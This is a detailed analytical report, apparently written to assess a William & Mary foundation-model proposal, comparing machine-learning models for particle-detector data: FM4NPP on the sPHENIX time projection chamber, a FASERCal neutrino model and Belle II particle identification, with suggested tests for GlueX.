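Particles would be harder to identify in recorded data than in simulation, and results from the standard method, geometrical reconstruction, give a rough idea of how much harder. Ali and colleagues found that this method separated pions from kaons at 3.5 GeV/c by 3.4 standard deviations in simulation but only 3.0 in beam data. If the scores for each particle type followed a bell curve and the dividing line were halfway between the two peaks, the share of misidentified particles would rise from about 4.5 to 6.7 percent. That is a larger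 relative change than the foundation model's improvement over the flows.

A neural network might lose more than this, because it can rely on details that the simulation gets wrong. For example, the simulation overestimates the number of photons, and Stevens suspects that the cause is how it treats the mirrors. The foundation model learned to reproduce the simulated number, so it has the same error. But a network can also learn directly from recorded tracks, and it would then learn the mirrors' effects without anyone having to model them.

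Stevens said that GlueX collected about 0.35 inverse femtobarns of data with the DIRC in 2020, and more in 2023 and 2025. The researchers could test the existing identifier on these data by running it unchanged on pions and kaons from ρ and φ decays, then fine-tuning it on some of the tracks and measuring the improvement on the rest. Giroux's talk in July 2026 presented the GlueX model without such a test. In his own talk, Fanelli described ongoing work on a more realistic simulation for the EIC, with all the bars and a magnetic field.

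Real collisions also send several particles into the DIRC at once. In 2024, Fanelli and colleagues described a reaction that produces five charged particles, at least two of which often cross the DIRC. Each light box serves 24 bars, so the hits of two particles can mix, and an identifier trained only on single tracks may mistake one particle's light for the other's. The researchers proposed simulating the light for each possible combination of particles and checking which best matches the observed hits. Two tracks that could each be a pion or a kaon give four combinations. This approach needs a simulation that keeps fast pions and kaons distinct, and for now the older normalizing flow does that better than the foundation model.

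## Brookhaven's foundation model for particle tracks

Brookhaven, one of the Genesis project's partners, has already built a model that sorts out the hits of many particles at once, but only for one detector. Park and colleagues introduced the model in August 2025 as FM4NPP, short for Foundation Model for Nuclear and Particle Physics, and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. William & Mary has not said whether any of the model's developers belong to Fanelli's team.

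### Ten million simulated collisions

FM4NPP learns from the time projection chamber of sPHENIX, an experiment that began taking data at Brookhaven's RHIC collider in 2023. The chamber is a cylinder of gas about 2.1 meters long and 78 centimeters in radius, in a magnetic field of 1.4 tesla. As in GlueX's drift chambers, charged particles knock electrons out of the gas, and these electrons produce the signal. In the sPHENIX chamber, an electric field pulls the electrons to the ends of the cylinder. Their arrival position gives two coordinates of a point on the particle's path, and their travel time gives the third.

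Software then merges neighboring hits into spacepoints, each with three coordinates and an energy. FM4NPP takes these spacepoints as input, one small processing step after the raw hits.

All the collisions behind the published results are simulated. *TPCpp-10M* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the public version of the data, which contains 10 million proton-proton collisions at 200 GeV. The researchers generated them with a standard program, Pythia, and passed the particles through a Geant4 model of the detector. These 10 million collisions have no labels. A smaller set is labeled with the particle that left each spacepoint, and has 70,000 collisions for training, 13,000 for validation and 7,000 for the final test. Park and colleagues give a total of more than 11 million collisions, slightly more than the public release.

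A collision leaves between a few hundred and several thousand spacepoints, from up to 100 tracks. A track in the GlueX DIRC simulation has about 50 hits, and the DIRC models receive hits already grouped by track.

The simulated data are also cleaner than recorded data would be. The researchers removed all spacepoints on tracks with fewer than five, because such short tracks almost always come from noise or chance combinations. They seem to have identified these tracks using the simulation's record of which particle left each point. Recorded collisions have no such record, so a model trained on them would have to handle the kind of points that were removed from FM4NPP's data.

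Learning from recorded data should otherwise be possible, since the first stage of training needs no labels. *Scaling Particle-Level Foundation Models on Real Heavy-Ion Collision Data* (Gonçalves, 2026) presented a model that learns from recorded collisions of heavy nuclei at CERN. However, its input is particles that other software has already reconstructed, which avoids most of the difficulty.

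### How the model reads a collision

FM4NPP reads its spacepoints as a sequence. To order them, Park and colleagues divided the chamber into 384 boxes, with six divisions by distance from the beam and eight in each of two angles. The sequence goes through the boxes from the innermost to the outermost, and the points within each box are sorted outward from the beam. This mostly keeps short stretches of a track together, whereas sorting all the points by distance from the beam would put points from different tracks next to each other at nearly every step. The researchers chose the angular boundaries so that each slice holds about the same number of points, and matched the radial boundaries to the detector's three groups of layers.

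The network is not a transformer but a newer design called Mamba. It goes through the list one spacepoint at a time and updates a running summary, h:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the spacepoint at position t. The network calculates Aₜ and Bₜ from xₜ, and they control how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of spacepoints, while in a standard transformer it grows with the square of that number. But everything the network needs from earlier points has to fit into a summary of fixed size. Anyone building a model that uses data from several GlueX detectors would face the same choice between the two designs.

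For each spacepoint, FM4NPP predicts the positions of the ten nearest spacepoints that are farther from the beam, several of which probably lie on the same track. Predicting the next item in the list, as language models do, would work badly because the next spacepoint often belongs to another track or lies across the boundary of a box, and the model would needlessly learn the researchers' sorting rules. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Points in crowded collisions have closer neighbors and are easier to predict, so the researchers adjusted the weight of each collision to compensate.

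This kind of training has a drawback for the William & Mary project. If a neighbor is equally likely to be in either of two places, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the point halfway between them, where there may never be a particle. FM4NPP therefore doesn't learn the range of possible outcomes and can't generate realistic collisions. Fanelli's DIRC models can be used as fast simulations because they predict probabilities. The Genesis project intends its model to handle both simulation and reconstruction, so it couldn't use Brookhaven's training method unchanged.

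### Larger models and more data

Park and colleagues trained six versions of FM4NPP, which differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

| Version | Parameters | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.34 million | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| m2 | 1.3 million | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| m3 | 5.3 million | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| m4 | 21 million | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| m5 | 84 million | 24 | 50 | 1,200 |
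| m6 | 188 million | 64 | 72 | 4,608 |

From m1 to m5, the prediction error on new collisions fell along a power law, so each doubling of the model's size reduced the error by about the same percentage. Language models scale similarly. At m6, the error leveled off.

To measure the effect of data, the researchers trained m3 on 1, 2.4, 11.6, 20, 47.6 and 100 percent of the collisions. The error again followed a power law and was still falling with the full set. Among models that used the same amount of computation, smaller ones did better when that amount was small, and larger ones overtook them as it grew.

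In *Foundation Models for Nuclear and Particle Physics*, a talk on the results, Osborn (2025) suggested that m6 leveled off for lack of data. The training schedule is consistent with this. Versions m3 to m6 each trained for 100,000 steps of 256 collisions, or 25.6 million collisions, which is a little more than two passes over the data. So m6 trained on no more data than m3, a model 35 times smaller. But the evidence for a plateau comes from a single model, and m6 may simply have needed more training steps. Training m5 and m6 for twice as long, and on half of the data, would help separate these explanations.

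Research on jets, the narrow sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, also points toward data. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + L∞

where L is the training loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of jets the model processes, and L∞ a floor that no model can get below. They found α ≈ 0.23 and β ≈ 0.06. The formula, fitted only to small models, predicted the loss of five larger ones to within 1 percent, although the largest used 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit.

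According to this fit, a team with ten times as much computing power should make its model only about 1.6 times larger and process about six times as many jets. Brookhaven's team instead increased its model's size about 550-fold from m1 to m6 while using the same collection of collisions. Uslu and colleagues also argue that some earlier jet models may have stopped improving because their data sets were too small. However, with β at 0.06, ten times as many jets lower the data term by only 13 percent.

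These numbers don't transfer directly to hits, because the jet model reads reconstructed particles and learns from labels. The jet model's paper also presents its explanation, that each particle carries less information than a word, as a hypothesis. Still, it seems possible to do well at tracking with a much smaller model than m6. *AlphaHits* (2026) presents a tracking model that also works from hits, and its largest and most accurate version has just over 19 million parameters.

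The William & Mary team could reuse the method more safely than the exponents. It could train several small models on GlueX data, fit a curve and predict how well a larger one would perform before paying to train it. Osborn said FM4NPP's pre-training study took more than 10,000 GPU-hours on a DOE supercomputer. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is more than $30,000, and the m6 run alone would cost about $14,000. A Phase I budget could cover this, but simulating the collisions and paying people to do the work would cost extra.

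### Testing the frozen model

Park and colleagues then froze m6's parameters and trained a small network, called an adapter, for each of three tasks. The adapters have 2.4 million parameters for track finding and 0.74 million each for particle identification and noise tagging. A laboratory would need to store one copy of m6 and the three adapters, about 192 million parameters in all. Fanelli's group adjusts the whole network for each task, which at m6's size would mean storing three full copies, or 564 million parameters.

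The track-finding adapter starts with a set of candidate tracks, each a list of learned numbers. It compares every candidate with every spacepoint, calculates the probability that they belong together, and assigns each spacepoint to the best match. A separate output estimates whether each candidate is a real track.

A found track counts as correct if it contains more than half of a particle's spacepoints and more than half of its own spacepoints come from that particle. Efficiency is the share of particles with a correct track, and purity is the share of found tracks that are correct. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how closely the whole grouping of spacepoints matches the true one. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random grouping.

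| Track finder | ARI | Efficiency | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EggNet | 0.726 | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Exa.TrkX | 0.877 | 91.8% | 66.4% |
| Adapter without FM4NPP | 0.724 | 78.0% | 64.5% |
| Adapter with FM4NPP | 0.945 | 96.1% | 93.1% |

EggNet and Exa.TrkX are neural networks that other groups designed for tracking. The Brookhaven team had to adapt both because the sPHENIX chamber doesn't provide all the inputs the networks were designed to use. The purity of Exa.TrkX also depends on a threshold that the user sets. Lowering it raised purity to 76.7 percent and reduced efficiency only to 90.0 percent. FM4NPP performs much better than Exa.TrkX at either threshold.

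FM4NPP also found more tracks than the official sPHENIX software. It found 99.6 percent of tracks with at least 20 spacepoints and a transverse momentum (the part perpendicular to the beam) above 1 GeV/c, compared with 94.6 percent for the official software.

In the other two tasks, a model labels each spacepoint. Recall in the table is the share of each class that the model labels correctly, averaged over the classes.

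| Model | Identification accuracy | Identification recall | Noise accuracy | Noise recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGEConv | 72.6% | 45.6% | 91.7% | 72.3% |
| OneFormer3D | 77.0% | 49.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Adapter without FM4NPP | 66.3% | 33.9% | 91.1% | 62.2% |
| Adapter with FM4NPP | 90.4% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The identification classes are pions, kaons, protons, electrons and everything else. Most spacepoints come from pions, so a model can have respectable accuracy while identifying hardly any kaons. In a breakdown by particle type, FM4NPP identified 27 percent of the kaon spacepoints, SAGEConv 3 percent and OneFormer3D none. The breakdown lists FM4NPP's overall accuracy as 85.5 percent instead of 90.4. The reason for the difference is unclear, but FM4NPP leads by a wide margin on both figures.

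"Noise" means something different here than in the DIRC studies. It refers to spacepoints from particles with a momentum below 60 MeV/c, not to sensors that fire at random. The cutoff follows from the radius R of a particle's curved path in a magnetic field B:

p = 0.3 B R

with p in GeV/c, B in tesla and R in meters. To reach the chamber's innermost layer, 30 centimeters out, a particle from the collision needs a path at least 30 centimeters across, or R = 0.15. This requires 0.3 × 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.063 GeV/c. Anything slower must have started elsewhere, usually when another particle struck the detector material.

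Pre-training clearly helped FM4NPP's adapter with this task, whereas Giroux and Fanelli found no benefit for filtering DIRC noise. The two results are compatible because a slow particle leaves a tight curl of neighboring points, which is close to what FM4NPP learned to predict, while random sensor noise has no shape. However, OneFormer3D did about as well on this task without such pre-training.

The comparison with the bare adapter exaggerates the effect of pre-training, because the adapter alone also has 188 million fewer parameters. A better control would be a network of the same total size that starts from random weights and learns only from the labeled collisions. Giroux and Fanelli ran a test of that kind for the DIRC and found a much smaller gain. But size is unlikely to explain everything, because OneFormer3D has 45 million trainable parameters and did far worse than FM4NPP at identifying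 particles.

### How much labeled data pre-training saves

To find out whether pre-training reduces the need for labels, the researchers trained track-finding adapters on between 100 and 70,000 labeled collisions. Larger versions of FM4NPP did better with every amount of labeled data. When labels were scarce, the pre-trained model's ARI was up to 2.9 times that of the bare adapter. With all 70,000, it was 1.3 times as high.

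This supports the explanation that abundant labels hide the value of pre-training, which may also have happened with the DIRC noise filter. The factor of 2.9 compares scores for the same number of labels, so it doesn't mean that the model needs 2.9 times fewer labels. Measuring that reduction would require picking a score and comparing how many labeled collisions each model needs to reach it.

Labels for GlueX are easy to produce in simulation, so needing fewer of them there mostly saves computing time. Labels are scarce in recorded data because the φ and ρ decays that supply them cover only some particles and momenta. Brookhaven's team has not tested its model with labels from recorded data, since all its labels come from simulation.

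### The follow-up study of October 2026

*Track Finding and Particle Identification Performance with Particle Physics Foundation Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the frozen m6 model with conventional software in more detail, again using data from the simulated sPHENIX chamber.

The conventional track-finding method links nearby spacepoints in adjacent layers into short chains, then extends each chain through the remaining layers. Both this method and FM4NPP found nearly all the tracks at high transverse momentum, where paths are almost straight, but FM4NPP found far more below about 1 GeV/c.

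Slow particles are hard to track because they scatter more in the material and bend more sharply, sometimes into loops. By the formula above, a particle from the collision with a transverse momentum between about 63 and 164 MeV/c enters the chamber but turns back before it reaches the outer wall. The conventional software often reports one such particle as several tracks, which lowers the software's purity. FM4NPP's purity stayed close to 100 percent.

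This is a real improvement, but it is partly on slower particles, which conventional software was never designed to handle well because physicists usually tune it for faster ones. Li and colleagues mention that other groups are developing separate programs for looping tracks, and those would be harder to outperform. In a preliminary comparison a year earlier, Osborn had warned that the two methods were being tested on different sets of tracks. FM4NPP had to find every track with at least five spacepoints, while the conventional method had to find only tracks that came directly from the collision and had at least 20. The new study uses the same rule to match tracks to particles for both methods, but doesn't specify which particles count toward the efficiency.

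FM4NPP did much worse at telling particle types apart. The researchers tested it at momenta from 0.8 to 1.2 GeV/c, where the task is hardest for this chamber. The conventional method compares the energy a particle loses in the gas with the average for each type at that momentum. Both methods classified the same tracks, which the conventional software had found.

| Particle to pick out | AUC, FM4NPP | AUC, conventional |
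|---|---|---|
| Pion | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| Kaon | 0.684 | 0.676 |
| Proton | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |

For kaons, FM4NPP puts 32 percent of pairs in the wrong order. The conventional method does about as badly overall and better at some cutoffs. The conventional score is also quite simple. It divides by the distance between the measured and expected energy loss without accounting for how widely the measurements usually scatter, so a more careful version might erase FM4NPP's lead.

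Li and colleagues consider the result impressive because the model received each spacepoint's energy during pre-training but had to predict only positions. The adapter still extracted enough information to match a method built for the purpose. The researchers suggest adding energy to the pre-training task, which might help somewhat. The main limit is the chamber, which its designers did not optimize for identifying particles. At 1 GeV/c, a kaon moves at 90 percent of the speed of light and a pion at 99 percent, and the two lose similar amounts of energy in the gas.

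A DIRC easily separates pions from kaons at that momentum. Training can't recover information that a detector didn't record, but a second detector may have recorded it. The weak kaon scores are therefore a reason to build the kind of model Fanelli's team has proposed. Li and colleagues take a similar view and list an experiment-wide model, which would include trackers, calorimeters and other systems, as a direction for future work.

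### Three related Genesis awards

Brookhaven and its partners are already working toward this. In *Foundation Models for Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Osborn (2026) told the collaboration behind the EIC's ePIC detector that internal laboratory funds for fiscal 2027 and 2028 would support work on adding silicon detectors and calorimeters.

The DOE has also selected several related projects for Phase I. Brookhaven National Laboratory lists three that closely resemble parts of Fanelli's:

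| Lead institution | Leader | Subject in the project's title |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Gunther Roland | FM4NPP for silicon trackers and electron colliders |
| Lawrence Livermore | Ron Soltz | "Multimodal enhancements" to FM4NPP |
| Stony Brook University | Jan Bernauer | Foundation models for "transferable particle tracking" |

These are probably the three coordinated proposals that MIT's *Extending FM4NPP Across Silicon Trackers and Lepton Collider Data* mentions. According to these slides, the teams intend to merge their work into one stronger Phase II proposal. They have discussed working with Jefferson Lab, Google and Nvidia, among others, and including a company would meet one of the Phase II rules. The merged group could be a strong competitor to Fanelli's team or, since Brookhaven takes part in both efforts, a natural partner.

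The MIT-led project will extend FM4NPP to the sPHENIX vertex detector, a silicon tracker close to the beam, so that the model learns from two systems in one experiment. It will also add old data from three experiments that studied electron-positron collisions at CERN's LEP collider, and from ZEUS, which studied electron-proton collisions at the HERA collider in Germany and is the closest existing match to the EIC.

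The team plans to spend three months preparing the data and three months training and measuring the improvement, in time for the DOE's six-month review. It plans to spend the last three months studying transfer between detectors and preparing the joint Phase II proposal, but under the DOE's published deadline, the proposal would be due much earlier, on December 17. At MIT, the award would pay for part of the time of two graduate students, a postdoctoral researcher and a research scientist.

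### What a review might measure

MIT also published the criteria by which it proposed that the DOE judge its project.

| What the team would compare | Proposed target |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on mixed data and on a single kind | Improvement on at least one silicon-tracker test and one test across facilities |
| Pre-trained models and models trained from scratch | At least four times less labeled data for selected tasks |
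| The extended model and the current FM4NPP | "Measurable" gains from the added data |
| Models pre-trained on ZEUS data, on tasks similar to those at the EIC | "Promising" transfer |

Only the requirement on labeled data contains a number. If a network trained from scratch needed 40,000 labeled collisions to reach a certain efficiency, the pre-trained one would have to reach it with 10,000. The team could still choose the tasks and the efficiency, which matters a great deal because savings tend to be larger at modest efficiencies than at high ones. The other targets are easier to meet, since any improvement larger than the statistical uncertainty would arguably count as measurable. The ZEUS target may not be ready for the review, because the plan schedules those transfer studies for the final three months.

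These criteria come from MIT's proposal and may have changed before the award became final. They don't apply to the William & Mary project, and neither the university nor the DOE has published criteria for it. Fanelli's team could still use two of them with little change. For the labeled-data target, it could measure how many φ and ρ decays in recorded GlueX data an identifier needs with and without pre-training. It could replace MIT's comparison with the current FM4NPP by comparing results from several GlueX detectors with results from one, and it should decide beforehand how large a gain would count as success.

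## A neutrino model that combines several detector systems

FM4NPP learns from one detector, so its results can't show whether combining several is better. Alonso-Monsalve, Cufino and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) came closer to testing this in *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors*, with a single network that learns from four detector systems in simulated neutrino collisions. Pre-training improved the network's performance considerably, and the network used all four systems. But the group did not compare it with separate models, the comparison most important for Fanelli's project.

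### The detector

The model is for FASERCal, a proposed upgrade to FASER, a CERN experiment that detects neutrinos from proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). FASER sits 480 meters from one of the collision points, and the neutrinos it detects have energies from hundreds to thousands of GeV. *Prospects and Opportunities with an upgraded FASER Neutrino Detector* (Abraham, Ai and colleagues, 2025) lists FASERCal among several options for the LHC run that starts around 2030. Only a one-module prototype exists so far, and it has recorded beam data at the FASER site, according to *Prototype of FASERCal detector at LHC Run 4* (Zhao, 2026).

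When a neutrino hits a nucleus, it can turn into its charged partner (an electron, a muon or a tau) in a charged-current interaction. In a neutral-current interaction, the neutrino escapes and leaves only debris from the nucleus. A tau decays almost at once into an electron, a muon or hadrons (particles made of quarks, such as pions), so the model has to distinguish six classes of collision.

| Detector system | What it records | What the model receives |
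|---|---|---|
| 3DCAL | Light in about 460,000 plastic scintillator cubes, where the neutrinos interact | Position and signal of each active cube |
| ECAL | Energy of electrons and photons | A 5 × 5 grid of energies |
| AHCAL | Energy of hadrons | Position and signal of each active cell, on a coarser grid |
| Muon spectrometer | Paths of muons that get through everything else | A summary of each track |

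The model receives the muon tracks as summaries, so it is only a partial test of learning from hits. There is also no standard software to compare it with. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues consider conventional reconstruction impractical for such dense collisions, whereas GlueX has a conventional method that works.

### How the model learns

The network is a sparse vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Here the patches are blocks of 12 × 12 × 10 cubes in the 3DCAL and 6 × 6 × 5 cells in the AHCAL. The network skips empty blocks, so a collision produces at most 392 calorimeter tokens.

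The 3DCAL and AHCAL tokens first go through separate attention layers. A set of learned vectors then collects information from all four systems, and the model bases its predictions on those vectors. The network has 32 million parameters and no mixture of experts. The network never directly compares individual hits in different systems, but training adjusts all its parts together. Fanelli's team could use a similar compromise if comparing every hit with every other takes too much computation.

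Pre-training began with masking, in which the researchers hid 75 percent of the occupied blocks and trained the network to predict which of the hidden cubes had signals and how strong those signals were. They sometimes hid the ECAL and muon inputs too, so the network had to predict one system's signals from another's. This directly trains the network to learn the correlations that interest Fanelli.

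The researchers then continued the training with what they call relational tasks, in which the network labels individual cubes. For each cube, it predicts whether the signal is a "ghost" that no real particle produced, whether it belongs to a primary particle, a secondary particle or background, and which type of particle caused it (electron or photon, muon, or hadron). Several particles can contribute to one cube, so the network gives the last two predictions as proportions.

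Only a simulation can supply these cube labels. Masking needs no labels, so it could run on recorded data, but FASER will have little recorded data. Abraham and colleagues expect about 16,000 neutrino interactions in a one-ton detector during the next LHC run, compared with the 1.2 million in the simulated data set. GlueX has recorded hundreds of billions of events, so it is in a much better position to try masking on real data.

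Pre-training took 1,011 GPU-hours in total, or about $3,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network to simultaneously predict the type of neutrino, the presence of a charm quark, several energies and momenta, and the point of interaction.

### What pre-training added

The group compared three versions of the same network. The table gives the AUC for picking out each class.

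| Class | No pre-training | Masking | Masking and cube labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron neutrino | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| Muon neutrino | 0.909 | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| Neutral current | 0.885 | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| Tau, decaying to hadrons | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| Tau, decaying to an electron | 0.892 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| Tau, decaying to a muon | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.835 |

For muon neutrinos, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9.1 to 4.2 percent. Masking accounts for most of the improvement. The cube labels increased the computation needed for pre-training by 73 percent and improved these scores only slightly, although they helped more with some rare signals.

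Pre-training also reduced the number of labeled collisions needed. With 1,000 of them, the fully pre-trained model reached an average AUC of 0.818 for the type of neutrino, while the network without pre-training reached 0.807 with 10,000. For charm quarks, pre-training reduced the number needed by about a factor of three. MIT's proposed target for its own Genesis project is a fourfold reduction, which the neutrino result would meet but the charm result would not.

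The count of 1,000 behind the tenfold saving leaves out the cube labels that the network had already learned from in about a million simulated collisions. With masking alone, the network scored 0.790 on 1,000 collisions, below 0.807. A team that pre-trained on recorded data, without cube labels, should therefore expect a smaller saving. With only 100 to 300 labeled collisions, pre-training did not consistently improve the estimates of energy and momentum.

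### Removing one detector at a time

All three versions use all four detector systems, so comparing them doesn't show the value of combining systems. To test that, Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues performed an ablation, blocking the finished model's input from one system at a time.

| System removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCAL | Average AUC, type of neutrino | 0.928 | 0.806 |
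| 3DCAL | Average AUC, charm | 0.866 | 0.647 |
| 3DCAL | Mean error in the point of interaction | 21 mm | 966 mm |
| AHCAL | AUC, neutral current | 0.939 | 0.854 |
| AHCAL | AUC, tau to hadrons | 0.939 | 0.857 |
| Muon spectrometer | AUC, muon neutrino | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Muon spectrometer | AUC, tau to muon | 0.848 | 0.751 |
| ECAL | Spread of the relative error in visible energy | 21% | 42% |

The losses make physical sense. Without the 3DCAL, the model can barely estimate where the neutrino interacted. *FASERCal* (Cavanagh, 2025) describes cubes 1 centimeter wide, which would make the 3DCAL two meters long, so the average error is about half its length. The other systems matter most for the particles they were built to measure.

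These figures probably exaggerate what each system contributes, because the model was trained on four inputs and then tested with three. A model trained without the ECAL from the start might learn to estimate the missing energy from the shape of the shower in the 3DCAL. Retraining the network without each system in turn would have measured each contribution more fairly.

Even then, the test would not settle the question for GlueX. Fanelli claims that a model should combine data from the four detectors before software reduces their hits to summaries, and the ablations don't test that. Four separate models with merged outputs would also do worse if one of them were missing, because four detectors record more than three.

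### Why the group says "foundation-style"

Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues use this term to mean that they pre-trained one network, adapted it to several tasks, tested it with few labels and reused it on data from other kinds of detector. They chose the term because they don't claim to have built a general-purpose model. In their view, a full foundation model would need to cover more detectors, undergo stricter tests of systematic errors and be calibrated with experimental data.

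One of their tests shows why they are cautious. They replaced GENIE, the program that had simulated the neutrino interactions, with another program, NuWro, and kept the incoming neutrinos and the detector the same. The average AUC for neutrino type barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.928, but the AUC for charm fell from 0.864 to 0.721. The charm AUC fell just as much for the network without pre-training, so pre-training didn't cause the drop or protect against it.

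### Evidence from other experiments

*AlphaHits* offers a cleaner test of the effect of adding a detector, because its developers trained the model both with and without calorimeter data. Adding the calorimeter data raised the AUC for recognizing collisions that produced a Higgs boson from 0.932 to 0.944. It also cut the typical error in missing transverse momentum, a sign of unseen particles, from 19.9 to 13.8 GeV. The tracking score rose slightly, from 0.806 to 0.819, although a calorimeter doesn't record tracks. Fanelli hopes data from one system will improve results for another in this way, but the *AlphaHits* data were simulated and didn't include overlapping collisions.

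In the same study, the model's tracking score was 0.891 before it had to share its network among nine tasks. Sharing lowered the score by far more than the calorimeter raised it. Fanelli's group has so far fine-tuned a separate copy of its model for each task, which avoids this problem.

A conventional network that received reconstructed particles and jets from both systems scored 0.924 on the Higgs task. AlphaHits scored higher even without the calorimeter. This favors learning from hits, but the conventional network's inputs were crude. For example, they reduced the evidence for a bottom quark in each jet to a yes or no.

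Belle II, an electron-positron experiment in Japan, provides evidence from recorded data. Its simplest method calculates how likely each detector's measurements would be for a particle of type α, and multiplies the results:

L(α) = L₁(α) × L₂(α) × … × L₆(α)

This loses nothing if the detectors' errors are independent for a given particle type and momentum. If two detectors each give odds of 3 to 1 for a kaon over a pion, their combined odds are 9 to 1. But if the same track error skewed both results, the true odds may be little better than 3 to 1. Abumusabh, Adachi and colleagues (2026), in *Charged-lepton identification at Belle II*, expect such correlations because every detector's calculation depends on the same track.

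*Charged-hadron identification at Belle II* (2025) reports that a small neural network can identify particles better than multiplying the detectors' likelihoods. The network takes the 36 likelihoods (six detectors times six particle types) along with the particle's momentum, direction and charge. In recorded data, it separated kaons from pions better than the simple product at all momenta and angles, without using any detector hits. If Fanelli's team compared its joint model only with a simple product, it could attribute to the hits a gain that a better way of combining the likelihoods would also have produced.

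Abumusabh and colleagues found that a learned combination, which also used more details from the calorimeter, identified electrons better than the simple product did. For muons, it was better in simulation but generally worse in recorded data. They left two detectors out of the simple product for electrons because including them made the results worse. One was poorly calibrated, and the other, which collects Cherenkov light from quartz bars much as a DIRC does, was hard to model for electrons that start showers.

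### The comparison GlueX needs

A fair test would give the same GlueX collisions to a joint model and to a set of separate models, one for each detector system. The team would train each separate model alone, freeze it, and train a small network to merge the outputs. *Physics at BES-III* (2008) describes a similar plan for identifying particles at BES-III, an experiment in China. The separate models should have as many parameters in total as the joint model, and the same pre-training and computing time.

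How much the separate models pass on matters too, so the test should include more than one version.

| Model | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Joint | Hits from all systems |
| Separate, with detailed outputs | A few hundred numbers from each system |
| Separate, with short outputs | One score per particle type from each system |
| Current GlueX software with a learned merger | The existing summaries |

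If the joint model outperformed separate models that pass on short outputs, but not ones that pass on detailed outputs, physicists could keep separate models and have them pass on more information. Only a clear improvement over the models with detailed outputs would show that one model has to learn the systems together.

Comparing the models at a single size could be misleading. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compares networks that mix images and text from the start with networks that first process them separately. For the same amount of computation, the two performed about equally, but early mixing worked best with more data and late mixing with more parameters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports that early mixing becomes more attractive as models grow. These results may not apply to detector hits, but Fanelli's team would be wise to fix the amount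 of computation and try several sizes of each model.

The team could also use simulation to check directly whether the joint model uses correlations between the detector systems. They could simulate every particle twice from the same starting point, then pair the tracker hits from one copy with the DIRC hits from the other. Each system's hits would look normal, but a decay or scatter in one system would no longer match the hits in the other. If the joint model did just as well on these mismatched pairs, it would not be using the correlations.

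The DIRC measurements by Ali and colleagues suggest how much a joint model could gain. If the model could use tracker hits to remove the error shared by all of a track's photons, only the random error would remain, 7.4/√27 ≈ 1.4 milliradians for 27 photons. The separation at 6 GeV/c would then rise from 1.3 to 2.0 standard deviations, and the share of misidentified particles would fall from about 25 to 15 percent. This is a best case for this one effect. The gain would be small at low momentum, so the team should set its targets by momentum range.

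It should also give separate scores for particles that reach every system and those that don't, since the DIRC covers only angles within 11° of the beam. *Particle identification with machine learning from incomplete data in the ALICE experiment* (2024) explains that simple networks need a fixed number of inputs, so each combination of detectors requires its own network. A transformer can accept whichever hits are available.

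The muon result at Belle II is a good reason to repeat the comparison on recorded ρ and φ decays. The team should also test what happens when one system is miscalibrated. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues found little effect when they shifted the signals of all three calorimeters together by up to 10 percent, but they have not yet shifted one alone. An error in one system could spread through a joint model, while physicists using separate models can leave out the faulty detector.

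A full comparison may be too much for nine months, but the team could start with two systems. Fanelli and colleagues' existing DIRC model receives only three numbers from the tracker. The team could add the drift chambers' hits as input, changing as little else as possible, to test whether the hits contain useful information that those three numbers leave out.

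## One training recipe tried on four kinds of detector

If the joint model works at GlueX, Fanelli hopes to transfer "the same pretrained model" to other experiments, according to William & Mary. The most thorough test of this idea on detector hits came in 2026, when physicists tried a training recipe called Panda V2 on four detectors. The recipe did well when they trained a new model for each detector, but moving a trained model from one detector to another worked less well.

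### Three kinds of transfer

An experiment can reuse another group's model design and train it from random weights on its own data. Fanelli and colleagues did this when they applied their EIC design to the GlueX DIRC. This saves the work of designing a model, but the new experiment still needs a full set of training data.

It can also reuse the trained weights, freeze them, and train only a small output network on its own data. This needs far less data and computing time, but it works only if what the model learned about one detector's hits also applies to the other's. Panda V2's developers tested this kind of transfer.

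With fine-tuning, the experiment starts from the borrowed weights and keeps training them. In *CURTAIN* (2026), Magel, Yu and Argüelles pre-trained a model on simulated signals from one layout of a neutrino telescope, a large array of light sensors in water or ice. They then fine-tuned it on a layout not used in pre-training. With 100,000 labeled events, the median error in a particle's direction was 2.09°, compared with 3.25° for a network that started from random weights. The model could be used on a new layout because it identifies each sensor by its position. Fanelli's DIRC models lack this flexibility because they use a separate token for each pixel.

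Some cases fall in between, as when Cardona-Giraldo and colleagues adapted their calorimeter model to lead by freezing nearly all of it and training one new expert.

### Who built Panda V2

Young, Jesús-Valls and colleagues presented the recipe in *Panda Diplomacy* (2026). Three of the five researchers work at SLAC, a partner in Fanelli's project, and the other two are at CERN and Tufts University. The DOE supported the work as part of the Genesis Mission. William & Mary has not said whether any of the five belong to Fanelli's team. Benjamin Nachman of SLAC is a more direct link, because he worked with Fanelli on the calorimeter model.

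The first version, *Panda* (2025), handled only liquid-argon detectors. For the second, the researchers used simulated data from four:

- a liquid-argon chamber of the kind that neutrino experiments use, 2.3 meters on each side
- the sPHENIX tracking chamber, which also supplied the data for Brookhaven's FM4NPP
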